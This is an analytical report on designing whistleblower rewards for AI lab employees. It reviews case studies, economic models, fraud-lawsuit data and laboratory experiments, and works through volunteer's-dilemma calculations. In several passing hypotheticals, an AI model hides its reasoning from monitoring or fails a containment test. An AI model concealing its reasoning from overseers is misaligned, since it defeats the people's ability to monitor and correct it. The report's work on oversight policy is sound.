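Hardly anyone at a lab would blow the whistle if people did so only when the money made it worthwhile. To find out what motivates whistleblowers, Beri and Baker studied 30 from many industries, chosen at random from lists kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, which supports whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020, and most are American. They spent roughly 90 to 180 minutes on each case, reading interviews, news reports and academic work, and recorded 58 facts about the person, the organisation and the report.

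At least 87 percent of the 30 whistleblowers appeared to have a moral motive, often alongside others. At least a third also had a grudge. Money was a motive in 27 percent of cases, and may have been the only motive for one whistleblower, Harry Markopolos, who reported Bernard Madoff's Ponzi scheme. The low figure for money is weak evidence about how well rewards work, because only four of the 30 used a legal process that could have paid them.

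Between 57 and 67 percent of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation, including 20 to 30 percent who lost their jobs unfairly, and at least four received death threats. (The ranges reflect cases where the evidence was unclear.) Reporting harmed the careers of 43 to 57 percent and helped those of 17 to 30 percent.

Non-financial concerns were the main deterrents for these whistleblowers. The most common was fear of losing social standing, in at least 47 percent of cases, followed by fear of retaliation, in at least 43 percent. In 12 of the 17 cases with enough evidence to judge, the whistleblower had doubted that anyone would act on the report. An employee with this doubt expects a lower chance of an award and sees less value in reporting for its own sake, so a regulator's record of acting on tips may matter more to them than a higher award percentage.

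The sample has serious weaknesses, most of which Beri and Baker acknowledge. It includes only people who spoke up and eventually succeeded, so it cannot show why others stayed silent. Famous whistleblowers may also be unusually principled, or unusually successful at presenting themselves that way. Beri and Baker tried to correct for this by comparing several accounts of each case. They also cite a 2010 study by Kesselheim and colleagues of pharmaceutical whistleblowers, whose main motives were integrity, justice and altruism even though all of them had sued under a law that offered large rewards.

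Chicago Booth's *Whistle-Blowers Act out of a Sense of Morality* describes a much larger study by Dungan, Young and Waytz, who analysed survey answers from more than 42,000 US government employees. Moral concerns mattered more to the decision to report than either fear of reprisal or satisfaction with rewards at work. Those were the ordinary rewards of a job, not payments for whistleblowing.

By contrast, CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Whistleblowing Works* (2024) explains the success of American reward laws by treating whistleblowing as a rational economic activity. The two views can be reconciled. An employee may want to report for moral reasons but be unable to afford losing her equity. A reward or a guarantee of her income could then enable her to report.

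Beri and Baker make ten recommendations for an AI whistleblower office and the law behind it:

- Pay whistleblowers a large percentage of the sanction.
- Set sanctions high enough to outweigh what a company gains by breaking the law.
- Forbid retaliation.
- Offer witness protection to people who face threats of violence.
- Accept anonymous tips.
- Protect whistleblowers' identities with strong cybersecurity.
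- Give the office enough staff and money to process tips well.
- Publicise it through press releases and mandatory training.
- Build trust by showing that it works, for example through public endorsements.
- Consider an advice service for people who are unsure whether they have seen a violation.

The 30 cases support the recommendations on retaliation and trust better than those on money, which Beri and Baker base mainly on economic theory and other researchers' experiments. The advice service would suit AI labs particularly well because staff there often cannot tell whether something dangerous is also illegal. Beri and Baker know of only one other paper on designing whistleblower policy for AI, Henry Wu's *AI Whistleblowers* (2025), which they describe as more theoretical than their own.

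### How large a reward should be

The sum for one employee suggests that rewards at AI labs should be very large, but economists who look at the whole system are more cautious. *A Theory of Whistleblower Rewards* (Givati, 2016) models a system in which whistleblowers suffer personal losses and rewards may encourage false reports. It finds that the best reward does not keep rising as those losses rise. A natural explanation is that a government can raise the reward to match greater losses up to a point, but eventually the sum needed is so large, and attracts so many false reports, that the government does better to pay less and find out about wrongdoing in other ways.

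The risk of false reports can also raise or lower the best reward. Besides wasting investigators' time, false reports give labs less reason to obey the rules. Suppose a lab that breaks the rules has a 50 percent chance of a $20 million penalty, while a lab that obeys them has a 10 percent chance of the same penalty because of a false accusation. Breaking the rules then adds $8 million to the expected penalty, instead of the $10 million it would add if obedient labs were never penalized. A somewhat larger reward might restore the difference by bringing in more true reports. But if false accusations succeed often enough, a larger reward shrinks the difference further.

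Beri and Baker cite Givati's model as showing that the best reward rises with what the whistleblower personally stands to lose. They conclude that AI whistleblowers should receive more than the usual 10 to 30 percent of sanctions unless the sanctions are large enough. Givati's model supports this conclusion only up to a point, which for AI depends on how well an agency can recognise a false report.

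Givati also finds that when the risk of false reports is small, paying whistleblowers works better than employing police and investigators. This is more encouraging for reports that an agency can check against a lab's records than for forecasts of what a model might do.

In *An Economic Model of Whistle-Blower Policy*, Heyes and Kapur (2009) examine how readily a regulator should act on tips and how severely it should punish the companies it catches. They model how whistleblowers would behave under competing psychological theories, and find that the best policy depends on which theory is right. In general, the regulator should neither impose the maximum penalty nor routinely pursue every complaint, even if pursuing complaints costs nothing.

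At a lab, the effect of a penalty on reporting would depend on the employee's motive. An engineer with a grudge would be more likely to report if the company faced a severe penalty, and might do so on weak evidence. A colleague who wanted the model fixed but believed in the company might keep quiet for fear of ruining it. Someone who only wanted a clear conscience might report whatever the penalty. Heyes and Kapur do not study the size of rewards, but their result creates a problem for schemes that pay a percentage of the penalty. Raising the penalty to fund a bigger award could discourage loyal employees, who may already be the most reluctant to report.

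Large rewards could also lead companies to tell their staff less. In a model described in McCombs School of Business' *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire*, a manager who finds a defect decides whether to tell an employee, who could either fix it or report it. Moderate rewards work well, but very large ones make employees so likely to report that managers stop telling them about problems. A lab could likewise restrict test results to a few senior people. Baker, Kulp, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, doubt that even stronger incentives would overcome a determined effort to compartmentalise information and keep employees loyal.

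In Iwasaki's (2025) model, as the reward for reporting to the government grows, employees at first become more likely to warn the company itself, but beyond a certain point they become less likely to, until nobody does. An employee who persuades her company not to break the law gives up any reward for reporting the violation, and the larger the reward, the more she loses. At an AI lab, this could mean that a danger becomes known only after a release.

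Employers might also become more selective about whom they hire. De Mot (2024), in *Whistle-blowing and the incentive to hire*, models an employer who rejects a productive worker for fear that she will report a violation. Competition for researchers may limit this effect at AI labs, but they could still avoid applicants known for raising safety concerns. None of these models uses data from AI labs, so they identify risks but don't show how large a reward would have to be to cause them.

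### Paying when there is no fine

To reward reports of dangerous but legal conduct, the government would need another way to calculate awards and another source of money for them. The simplest option is a law that promises a fixed sum for any report of a serious danger that a panel of experts confirms. Because the employee would not have to wait for a successful prosecution, her chance of payment could be much higher. If that chance were 80 percent, an award of $1.25 million would cover the evaluator's expected loss, whereas a 20 percent chance would require $5 million. The $30,000 maximum under WHIP, the Justice Department's fraud programme, would cover only 3 percent of that loss.

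Fixed awards could arrive within months, and the government would know the amount of each in advance, but not how many it would have to pay. The main danger is false or exaggerated claims, because no court would test the evidence. Spagnolo, Buccirossi and Immordino, in *Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud*, note that fraudulent reports have not been a major problem for several US programmes. They nevertheless conclude from their model that sanctions against such reports should be tougher where severe retaliation makes larger rewards necessary, and that the legal system must be precise enough to tell true reports from false ones. An AI law would have to punish fabrication without punishing honest mistakes, or an engineer who was 70 percent sure that an AI model was hiding its reasoning would have good reason to say nothing.

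A levy on AI developers could fund the rewards. If five labs each paid $10 million a year, the pool could cover 40 awards of $1.25 million annually. The money would be available as soon as a claim succeeded, at no cost to taxpayers. But careful labs would subsidise careless ones unless the levy rose for companies with confirmed problems. A levy does not itself encourage false claims, but an office with a full pool and few good reports might become too willing to pay for bad ones.

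Income replacement would cover a whistleblower's losses rather than offer her a gain. South Korea's public-interest whistleblower law already provides relief money for losses such as legal costs and missed wages. At a lab, the payment would also have to cover unvested equity, which is hard to value if the company's shares do not trade publicly.

Guaranteeing the evaluator's $2 million would cost the government $1 million on average, the same as offering her a 20 percent chance of a $5 million award. She would probably prefer the guarantee because it removes the risk of losing everything. It also gives her little reason to invent a claim, unless she already expects to lose her job and wants to be paid for losing it. Payments could begin as soon as she was dismissed. To stop companies from retaliating at public expense, the government could recover the money from any employer that had acted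 unlawfully.

An agency could reduce the delay by paying part of an award when it confirmed the main facts and the rest when the case ended. WHIP does something similar by allowing payment when prosecutors bring charges. An early $300,000 might let an employee pay her rent and her lawyer while she waited. But some of those cases would later fail, and the agency would have to either write off the money or try to recover it from someone who had acted in good faith. More thorough checks before payment would reduce the risk of false claims but bring back some of the delay.

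For conduct that is dangerous but legal, income replacement plus a modest fixed award looks like the best combination. It would remove the evaluator's largest loss without offering millions of dollars for a claim that no court had tested. A levy could pay for both. Percentage awards would still make sense where a lab had broken the law and the penalty was large, as it could be in Europe.

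## Do rewards bring more and better reports?

Larger rewards bring in somewhat more reports of fraud, and the extra reports seem to be at least as good as the rest. The evidence comes mainly from lawsuits against American companies accused of cheating the government. Laboratory experiments find much larger effects, but with rewards of a few dollars. Nobody appears to have tested rewards at an AI lab, where pay is far higher, staff are often unsure how dangerous a model is, and the company may have broken no law.

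### Evidence from fraud cases

Employees expose a larger share of fraud in health care, where the law is most likely to pay them for it. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009), Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004, reading about 800 news articles per case to identify who first exposed each one. The government pays many health care bills, so an employee who exposes fraud there can often claim a reward under the False Claims Act. Employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in health care, but only 14 percent in other industries. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for other differences between industries.

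These shares cover only frauds that somebody discovered. Employees' share could be high in health care because they report more, or because auditors and journalists find less. The successful False Claims Act whistleblowers in the sample also collected $46.7 million on average, more than 150 times what a 30 percent share of one SB 53 penalty would pay.

Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that legal protection had any effect. Employees did not expose a larger share of frauds after Congress strengthened protection for corporate whistleblowers in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. This is discouraging for the new AI laws, which protect whistleblowers but do not pay them. However, the sample ends only two years after the Act, and many employees may not have known about their new rights.

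*Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) comes closer to a true experiment. Three US appeals court rulings, issued at different times, increased what whistleblowers could gain under the False Claims Act, either by raising the damages or penalties they could share in or by giving them more power in settlement talks. Each ruling bound only the lower courts in that appeals court's region, so the study could compare the affected courts with the others, before and after each ruling. It used more than 5,000 lawsuits filed between 1994 and 2012.

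Whistleblowers filed 6.9 percent more suits in the affected courts. The Justice Department spent 36.5 percent longer investigating the average suit, which suggests that it found the information worth pursuing. The share of suits that the department joined rose by 3.2 percent, and the share that settled rose by 3 percent. These whistleblowers could claim a reward before the rulings, so the 6.9 percent increase is the effect of raising a reward rather than introducing one. An AI law that created the first reward for safety reports might have a larger effect.

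Dey and colleagues also tracked up to 1,168 whistleblowers and compared them with co-workers of the same gender and similar age who had held similar jobs. The whistleblowers' annual income was $5,500 to $6,500 lower, even ten years later, but they could expect an average reward of about $140,000, enough to cover the loss for more than 20 years. The income figures are rough because they come from the median income of each person's neighbourhood.

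AI lab staff would fare much worse under the same programme. For an evaluator who earns $1 million a year, $140,000 is about seven weeks' pay. It would cover 14 percent of the $1 million in equity she could expect to lose in the earlier example.

### Evidence from the laboratory

Because experimenters create the misconduct themselves, they can count how many employees saw it and kept quiet, which is impossible with fraud records. In *Motivating Whistleblowers*, Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2020) recruited 471 people at a Californian university and assigned them roles as members of small firms or of the public. Each firm had a manager and two employees, who first solved puzzles together to build some loyalty. The manager could then double the firm's shared earnings by breaking the law, which cost six members of the public $1 each.

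Each employee decided in advance whether to report a manager who did this. Reporting cost the employee $2.50 and the manager $7. In some sessions the employee received a $5 reward for reporting, for a net gain of $2.50. Butler and colleagues also varied whether members of the public knew that the manager's conduct cost them money and whether they could send the whistleblower a smiling or frowning face.

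| Public knew of the harm | Public could judge the whistleblower | Would report without a reward | Would report with a reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 19% | 59% |
| No | Yes | 9% | 40% |
| Yes | No | 23% | 21% |
| Yes | Yes | 18% | 57% |

The reward at least tripled reporting in three of the four settings. The settings in the first two rows are the most like an AI lab before an accident, when the public does not know that a skipped test has put it at risk. Rewards worked well there, and employees were less willing to report if the public could judge them. This supports letting AI whistleblowers claim rewards anonymously, as the SEC does.

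Schmolke and Utikal (2016), in *Whistleblowing*, compared rewards with fines for staying silent and with simply telling people that they must report. Their 505 participants, at a German university, played in groups of five, and each began with 100 points. One person in each group could raise his own total and a second person's to 120, which cut a third person's to 60 and left the other two unaffected. One of the unaffected people did not know about the choice but could punish him if somebody told her. Whoever told her lost 6 points.

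| Rule | Gained from the misconduct | Unaffected | Lost from the misconduct | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No incentive | 12% | 18% | 71% | 33% |
| 10-point reward | 44% | 88% | 100% | 77% |
| 50-point reward | 78% | 94% | 94% | 89% |
| 10-point fine for silence | 87% | 93% | 93% | 91% |
| 50-point fine for silence | 94% | 89% | 100% | 94% |
| Duty to report, with no penalty | 47% | 41% | 76% | 55% |

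A point was worth five euro cents, so a reward of half a euro more than doubled the overall reporting rate. It worked least well on people who had gained from the misconduct. Many AI lab employees are in that position because they own shares that could lose value if a safety problem delayed a release. The larger reward persuaded most of the people who had gained to report, which suggests that a reward for AI lab staff has to be large relative to what they make from the company's success.

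Fines for staying silent worked slightly better than rewards, but Schmolke and Utikal doubt that they would outside the experiment, because an authority that does not know about misconduct cannot know who stayed silent about it. AI labs may be an exception, since investigators could use access logs after an accident to find out who had opened the test results. But if silence were fined, anyone who had already waited too long to report would have a reason to keep waiting, because a late report would reveal her earlier silence.

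A duty to report, on its own, raised the overall reporting rate from 33 to 55 percent, and it costs almost nothing to introduce. A lab could write one into its employment contracts or code of conduct without a new law. The duty might have less effect in a lab than in the experiment, where participants didn't risk their careers by reporting.

Both experiments have limits that matter for AI. Employees knew for certain that the misconduct had happened, and anyone entitled to a reward was sure to end up better off. An engineer who suspects that a model is hiding its reasoning can be sure of neither. Under the American AI laws, a percentage award would probably cover only a small part of her losses, but neither experiment tested a reward that left the whistleblower worse off. Each experiment also carried out only one randomly chosen person's decision, so nobody could wait for a colleague to report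 first.

High pay could also affect which wrongdoing people report. Schmolke and Utikal describe an experiment by Stikeleather in which better-paid employees were more willing to report theft from the company and felt a stronger moral duty to do so. A well-paid engineer might likewise be quick to report a colleague for selling the lab's secrets, but gratitude to the lab could keep her quiet if the lab itself had hidden a failed test.

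Whistleblowing is hard to study realistically. *Whistleblowing Paradigms* (Fischer and Gollwitzer, 2023) compares hypothetical scenarios, people's memories of real cases, staged situations and economic games, and describes finding a valid method as important but challenging. The experiments are better evidence that rewards can change people's minds than of how many AI researchers they would persuade.

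### Do rewards prevent misconduct?

A reward can do good even if nobody claims it, because a company that expects its staff to report violations has more reason to obey the law. Evidence for this comes from Medicare, the US health insurance programme for people over 65. In *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?*, Leder-Luis matched successful whistleblower lawsuits with records of what health-care providers billed. He estimates that deterrence from $1.9 billion in settlements saved Medicare nearly $19 billion. In one case, involving fraudulent spine surgery, patients' health also improved modestly.

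Leder-Luis chose successful lawsuits, so the average suit may deter less. Chicago Booth's *Do Corporate Whistle-Blower Laws Actually Deter Fraud?* reports that Heemin Lee, who studied companies covered by reward laws, also concluded that such laws can help deter fraud. Butler and colleagues cite research by Call and co-authors as evidence that the SEC's rewards have had rather positive effects.

The experiments are less clear. In Butler and colleagues' study, managers seemed to break the law less often when employees could earn a reward, but so few broke it that the difference could easily be due to chance. Schmolke and Utikal found the opposite. About a third of the people who could take the selfish option did so when the reward was 50 points, compared with 6 percent when there was no incentive. Fewer than 20 people faced that choice under each rule, so this is also weak evidence.

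Deterrence would be harder to achieve and measure at AI labs. When a hospital stops overbilling, the change shows up in millions of insurance claims, but no comparable record exists of the safety tests that labs skip. A reward that depends on a fine also gives a lab no reason to avoid conduct that is dangerous but legal.

### Does money drive out moral motives?

Some people who would report out of conscience might hesitate if a reward is offered, an effect economists call crowding out. This would be a serious problem at AI labs if the staff most likely to report are those with the strongest moral motives, as Beri and Baker's cases suggest. A researcher who would have reported a failed containment test without a reward might hold back if she thought a $300,000 award would make her look greedy.

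Butler and colleagues designed their experiment partly to look for this effect. They expected public approval to encourage whistleblowers less if the public knew they were being paid, but found no sign of this. When the public knew about the harm and could send a smile or a frown, a reward raised reporting from 18 to 57 percent.

Butler and colleagues did find that a reward had no effect in one setting, where the public knew about the harm but could not respond to the whistleblower. They speculate that employees in this setting already felt a moral reason to report, and that payment weakened that reason about as much as it added a financial one. Only 46 people made decisions in that setting, but if the result is real, it could apply to an employee who anonymously reports the cause of an AI accident that is already in the news.

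Schmolke and Utikal found no strong crowding out either. Among people who had lost from the misconduct, and so had the best reason to report it, the reporting rate rose from 71 to 100 percent with the small reward. Schmolke and Utikal also describe a survey in which Feldman and Lobel asked people what they would do if they discovered fraud at work. People with a strong inner motive to report gave similar answers whatever the law offered, while those with a weak one were most willing to report when the law included a large fine or a large reward.

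This evidence suggests that a reward would recruit some of the less committed staff without losing many of the committed ones. But in Butler and colleagues' experiment, only strangers could express disapproval. The researchers deliberately did not let co-workers send messages, and lab staff may care most about what their immediate co-workers think.

A lab or government that still worries about crowding out could let whistleblowers give the money away. In a recent experiment, Kelly, Lennard and Tian compared cash with prosocial rewards, which benefit other people instead of the whistleblower. Participants decided whether to report possible misconduct in their organisation without being sure that it had happened or how much harm it had done, which makes the experiment more relevant to AI safety than most. Prosocial rewards increased reporting compared with no reward and were no less motivating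 than cash. There was also weak evidence that prosocial rewards, unlike cash, worked by making a report seem more moral.

A donation to safety research might therefore appeal to an AI researcher who would be embarrassed to accept a payment. But it would not replace any equity she lost by reporting, so it is better suited to internal reports at a company that treats its whistleblowers well, where she mainly risks awkwardness, than to a report that could end her job.

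### Do rewards attract false reports?

Critics also fear that money will tempt people to exaggerate or invent claims. *New Whistleblower Rules Encourage a Nation of Paid Informants*, a commentary published by Mondaq in May 2026, asks whether the spread of American reward programmes will distort what people report. Heese, Dey and Pérez-Cavazos (2019), in *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs*, found that only 30 percent of the False Claims Act suits in their sample ended in a settlement, which they note raises the concern that many of the allegations have no merit. But suits can also fail because the evidence is too thin or the law is unclear, so the other 70 percent were not necessarily based on false reports.

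A better test is whether larger rewards make the average report worse. After the three court rulings, the Justice Department joined a larger share of suits, and a larger share led to settlements. Both shares should have fallen if larger rewards mainly attracted people with bad cases. The rise in settlements is weaker evidence, because the rulings also gave whistleblowers more power in settlement talks. In an earlier version of *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2007) likewise concluded that rewards help expose fraud against the government without increasing frivolous suits.

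Legal protection can attract false reports too, if it saves people from dismissal. Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2018), in *Whistleblower Protection*, tested this with 600 people, most of them students in Hamburg. An employer could profit by breaking a rule that protected a third party. An employee could then ask a prosecutor to investigate, whether or not the employer had broken the rule. Investigating cost the prosecutor money. Finally, the employer could dismiss the employee. Half the employees were less productive than the worker who would replace them, so they could expect to lose their jobs.

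In one version of the game, employees had no protection. In another, the employer could not dismiss anyone who had made a report, even a false one.

| | No protection | Protection for any report |
|---|---|---|
| Less productive employees who reported real misconduct | 76% | 97% |
| More productive employees who reported real misconduct | 64% | 89% |
| Less productive employees who reported when nothing was wrong | 23% | 81% |
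| More productive employees who reported when nothing was wrong | 14% | 38% |
| Reports that prosecutors investigated | 93% | 65% |

Protecting whistleblowers led to more true reports but an even larger increase in false ones. The share of reports that were true fell from 71 to 58 percent, so prosecutors investigated fewer of them. Employers therefore had little to fear from the extra reports and broke the rule at least as often as before.

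An AI whistleblower office could run into the same trouble. Suppose it has enough staff to investigate 50 reports a year. If it receives 40 reports and 71 percent are true, it will find about 28 real problems. If it receives 100 and only 58 percent are true, it can investigate half of them and will find about 29, unless it can tell in advance which reports are true. The office would receive more than twice as many reports but find only about one more problem, and it would leave about 29 others unexamined. To find those, it would need more investigators or a quick way to check claims against a lab's records.

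Mechtenberg and colleagues also tested a stricter rule, under which an employee kept her job only if an investigation confirmed her report. False reports fell sharply, employers committed misconduct less often, and employees still reported real misconduct more than they did with no protection. The rule may work less well in real workplaces, because employees in the game always knew whether their employer had committed misconduct and so could not make an honest mistake.

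Honest mistakes would be common at an AI lab, and under the stricter rule an employee could lose her job for any one of them. A sensible compromise would be to forbid retaliation against anyone who reasonably believed her report, but to pay awards only after an investigator has confirmed the main facts. Guaranteed income falls between protection from retaliation and an award, so the office could pay a few months of it to anyone with a reasonable belief and the rest only after the facts are confirmed.

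### Do rewards draw reports away from the company?

Companies often complain that rewards encourage employees to bypass the people who could fix a problem fastest. The Institute for Legal Reform's *Proposed Amendments to the False Claims Act* (2020) makes this case for business, arguing that the Act undermines internal compliance programmes by letting employees ignore their employer's reporting rules and go straight to court. The institute would limit such employees to 10 percent of the recovery and cap all awards at $15 million.

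The 10 percent limit would matter far more to an AI lab employee than the cap. With a 10 percent share instead of 30 percent, the government would have to collect three times as much from the lab for the reward to offset the evaluator's expected loss of equity.

There is little evidence that larger rewards weaken internal reporting. After the three court rulings, Dey and colleagues found no fall in the share of whistleblowers who had first raised the problem inside the company. This is reassuring about rewards of the size offered under the False Claims Act, but not about the much larger ones that Iwasaki warns against on the basis of a model. The data also covered only complaints that ended in a lawsuit. If larger rewards led an employee to let a violation grow before telling her manager, the data would not reveal the delay as long as she still complained internally before suing.

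Heese and colleagues found that only half of the whistleblowers in their sample had reported internally first. Those at badly governed companies were less likely to do so, with good reason, since such companies were also less likely to open an internal investigation and more likely to retaliate. According to the whistleblowers' own accounts in the 2021 study, the accused companies mostly ignored the problem and opened an investigation in only 6 percent of cases. These accounts leave out companies that fixed the problem, since nobody had to sue them. Even so, they suggest that many employees report externally because internal reporting has failed, not because they want the reward.

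Who receives a report also affects whether people make one. In a second experiment with 364 participants, Schmolke and Utikal varied whether the person who could punish the misconduct had gained or lost from it. When she had lost, 76 percent of the other victims were willing to tell her, compared with 41 percent of victims when she had gained. Participants expected her to punish the misconduct less if she had gained from it, and she did. The executives who receive an internal report about an unsafe model may also profit from releasing the model on time.

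In *The Hidden Costs of Whistleblower Protection*, Wallmeier (2023) ran an experiment in which a manager could embezzle money and an employee who saw it could trigger an investigation. The two then played a game in which each could earn more by trusting the other. The results suggest that protecting the employee could deter embezzlement but might also damage cooperation between the two. Safety staff at an AI lab depend on engineers to tell them about problems informally, so a loss of trust could mean that fewer problems come to light.

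Current rewards cannot draw reports of dangers that break no law away from the company, because no outside agency would pay for such reports. The fixed awards described earlier would create that risk, but a government could reduce it by copying the SEC's 120-day rule. If an employee told her lab first and the government within 120 days, her report would count from the day she told the lab.

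## When each employee waits for another to report

Butler, Serra and Spagnolo, like Schmolke and Utikal, tested whether a reward would persuade people to report when they could not leave it to somebody else. Employees at an AI lab often can leave it to somebody else, which creates a volunteer's dilemma. In *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985), the sociologist Diekmann modeled this problem as a simple game that gives a rough idea of how likely it is that everyone waits and how much a reward would help.

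### How likely it is that nobody reports

Suppose *N* colleagues know the same fact, and each must decide whether to report it without knowing what the others will do. If at least one of them reports it, each gains *b*, the value to her of having someone deal with the danger. Anyone who reports loses *c*, which stands for the risk to her equity and career. Because *c* is smaller than *b*, an employee would report if she knew that everyone else would stay silent, but not if she knew that a colleague would report.

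Kopányi-Peuker (2018) points out in *Yes, I'll do it* that the game has *N* stable outcomes in which exactly one person reports. To reach one of them, the colleagues need a way to settle who will report. If they have none, the natural solution treats them all alike, and each stays silent with the same probability, *s*.

An employee who reports ends up with *b* − *c*. If she stays silent, she gets *b* only if at least one of the other *N* − 1 people reports, which has a probability of 1 − *s*^(*N* − 1). In equilibrium the two choices must be worth the same to her. If reporting were better, everyone would report and she could safely leave it to them. If silence were better, nobody would report and she would want to. So:

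*b* − *c* = *b* × (1 − *s*^(*N* − 1))

Rearranging gives the probability that any one person stays silent:

*s* = (*c*/*b*)^(1/(*N* − 1))

The probability that all *N* stay silent is *s*^*N*, or:

(*c*/*b*)^(*N*/(*N* − 1))

Suppose *b* is 10 and *c* is 4. An employee who knows that nobody else is aware of the problem will certainly report it. If two employees know, each stays silent 40 percent of the time, and both do so 16 percent of the time. If ten know, each stays silent about 90 percent of the time, and the chance that nobody reports is 36 percent. With fifty, that chance is 39 percent, and it stays below 40 percent however many people know.

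Waiting gains them nothing on average. Each of the ten can expect 6, the same as she would get by reporting the problem herself, because the risk that nobody reports cancels out the chance of benefiting from someone else's report. If they drew lots instead, one person would give up 4 and the group would gain 96 in total rather than 60. Diekmann concludes that a rational player has a definite right choice only when the players can talk freely. Lab colleagues can talk, but they may be wary of using systems that their managers can search to discuss reporting to a regulator.

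### What a reward changes

Suppose the government pays everyone who reports, and the reward is worth 2 to each of them after allowing for the chance that it never arrives. The net cost of reporting falls from 4 to 2. By the same formula, the chance that all ten colleagues stay silent falls to about 17 percent, less than half what it was.

The effect is smaller if everyone who reports has to share a single pot of 2. Chen, Gross and Dieckmann (2013), in *Shared rewarding overcomes defection traps in generalized volunteer's dilemmas*, work out the equilibrium for this case. Call the pot *R*. The government pays it out if at least one person reports, so it expects to pay *R* × (1 − *s*^*N*). It expects *N* × (1 − *s*) people to report. Dividing the first amount by the second gives the average share, and an employee is indifferent between reporting and waiting when:

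*b* × *s*^(*N* − 1) + *R* × (1 − *s*^*N*) / (*N* × (1 − *s*)) = *c*

The first term is what her report achieves, which counts only if nobody else would have reported. The second is her expected share of the pot. The equation has no simple formula for *s*, but a computer can solve it. With ten colleagues, the average share is about 1.15, and the chance that nobody reports falls only to about 25 percent.

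| Colleagues who know | Nobody reports: no reward | Each reporter gets 2 | Reporters split 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16% | 4% | 7% |
| 6 | 33% | 14% | 22% |
| 10 | 36% | 17% | 25% |
| 50 | 39% | 19% | 28% |

The shared pot looks worse mainly because it costs the government less. To reduce silence among ten colleagues to 17 percent, the government would need a pot of about 3.9. It would then pay out about 3.3 on average, the same as if it offered each person 2.

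If each employee would receive at least 4 for reporting, enough to cover her cost, none has a reason to stay silent, even if she is certain that a colleague will report too. With a shared pot, all ten would report only if the pot were at least 40. But a government doesn't need ten reports, and a pot of 10 cuts the chance that nobody reports to about 4 percent.

A modest pot can do more when a regulator would act only on several matching reports, say three. A lone report then achieves nothing, and without a reward everyone may stay silent indefinitely. Chen and colleagues show that this silence is no longer stable once the pot exceeds one person's cost of reporting, because the first person to come forward would collect all of it.

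If one unit in the example is $250,000, the cost of 4 is $1 million, which is the equity the evaluator in the earlier example could expect to lose. A reward worth 2 is $500,000. An award would have to be $2.5 million to be worth that much to her if she had a 20 percent chance of receiving it. At the same odds, a 30 percent share of one SB 53 penalty is worth $60,000. Offering that share to each of ten colleagues would lower the chance that all of them stay silent from 36 to 34 percent.

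### Paying everyone, splitting one award or paying only the first

Suppose employees all decide at the same moment whether to report, and each reporter is equally likely to be first. Paying the whole award to the first reporter then gives each reporter the same amount on average as splitting it equally among them. The chance that nobody reports is also the same under both rules, unless employees dislike risk. The rules have different effects when employees can choose when to report.

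Weesie (1994), in *Incomplete Information and Timing in the Volunteer's Dilemma*, studies versions of the game in which players can see what others do, so each must decide how long to wait. Kopányi-Peuker describes an experiment by Babcock and colleagues in which groups of three had two minutes for one member to make an investment that benefited them all. Someone invested in about 84 percent of the groups, but in around two-thirds of those, only in the last moments. At a lab, the deadline might be a model's release, and a report made the evening before would leave a regulator no time to check it.

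Paying only the first reporter is the best way to get employees to report sooner. If the award is worth more than what an employee stands to lose by reporting, she would rather report than have a colleague do it, and employees race to be first. If the award is worth less than that, she still hopes somebody else will go first, but she now risks losing the award by waiting. For the evaluator with $1 million at risk, the race would start at an award of about $5 million.

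A race to report first lowers the quality of evidence, however. An engineer who suspects that a model hides its reasoning might need three weeks to rule out a bug in the monitoring software. If she thinks a colleague is about to report, she may send what she has on the first day. She also has a reason not to ask that colleague for help. Once a rumour spreads that someone has reported, everyone else can expect no reward for coming forward, even if they hold the logs that would prove the case. The False Claims Act and the Justice Department's Criminal Division programme both come close to rewarding only the first person to report.

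When every reporter receives a full reward, colleagues can compare notes without reducing anyone's payment, and investigators can check several accounts against one another. But employees also have less reason to hurry, since reporting second doesn't reduce their reward, and the total cost is hard to predict. If each of ten people needed $1 million in expected value to come forward, the government would have to expect to pay $10 million, even though all ten might submit the same memo. It could limit this by paying only for information it did not already have, but that would bring back some of the race to report first.

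Splitting a single award keeps the government's total payment the same however many employees report. But equal shares give employees little reason to report quickly, and each new reporter reduces the others' shares, so an employee who has reported might prefer that her colleagues never find out. An equal split also pays the person who supplied the test logs no more than someone who heard about the test secondhand. The SEC avoids some of these problems because it can give more to people who contributed more or reported earlier.

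For most AI safety concerns, the best reward scheme would probably give the largest share to the first person to make a useful report and smaller payments to later reporters who add useful evidence. Investigators would often need several witnesses to establish what a model did and what managers knew. Paying only the first reporter makes more sense when a release is days away and a regulator could check the claim quickly.

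### What experiments find

The model predicts that in larger groups, each member is less likely to volunteer and it is more likely that nobody does. According to *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025), experiments support the first prediction but typically not the second.

Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, tested groups of 2 to 12 people. Individuals volunteered less often in larger groups, as the model predicts, but larger groups were also less likely to have no volunteer. Kopányi-Peuker tested much larger groups, with 648 people each making a single decision. If anyone in a group volunteered, every member received €10. Volunteering cost €5 in some groups and €8 in others. The table compares the share of people who volunteered with the formula's prediction.

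| Group size | Predicted, cost €5 | Observed, cost €5 | Predicted, cost €8 | Observed, cost €8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 29% | 31% | 11% | 20% |
| 15 | 5% | 20% | 2% | 11% |
| 39 | 2% | 23% | 1% | 23% |
| About 100 | 1% | 21% | Under 1% | 18% |

Every group of 15 or more had at least one volunteer. Among the groups of three, 67 percent had at least one when volunteering cost €5, and 41 percent did when it cost €8. There was only one group of 39 and one of about 100 at each cost, but the volunteering rates are based on many separate decisions. In a group of 15 where each person has a 20 percent chance of volunteering, the chance that nobody does is under 4 percent.

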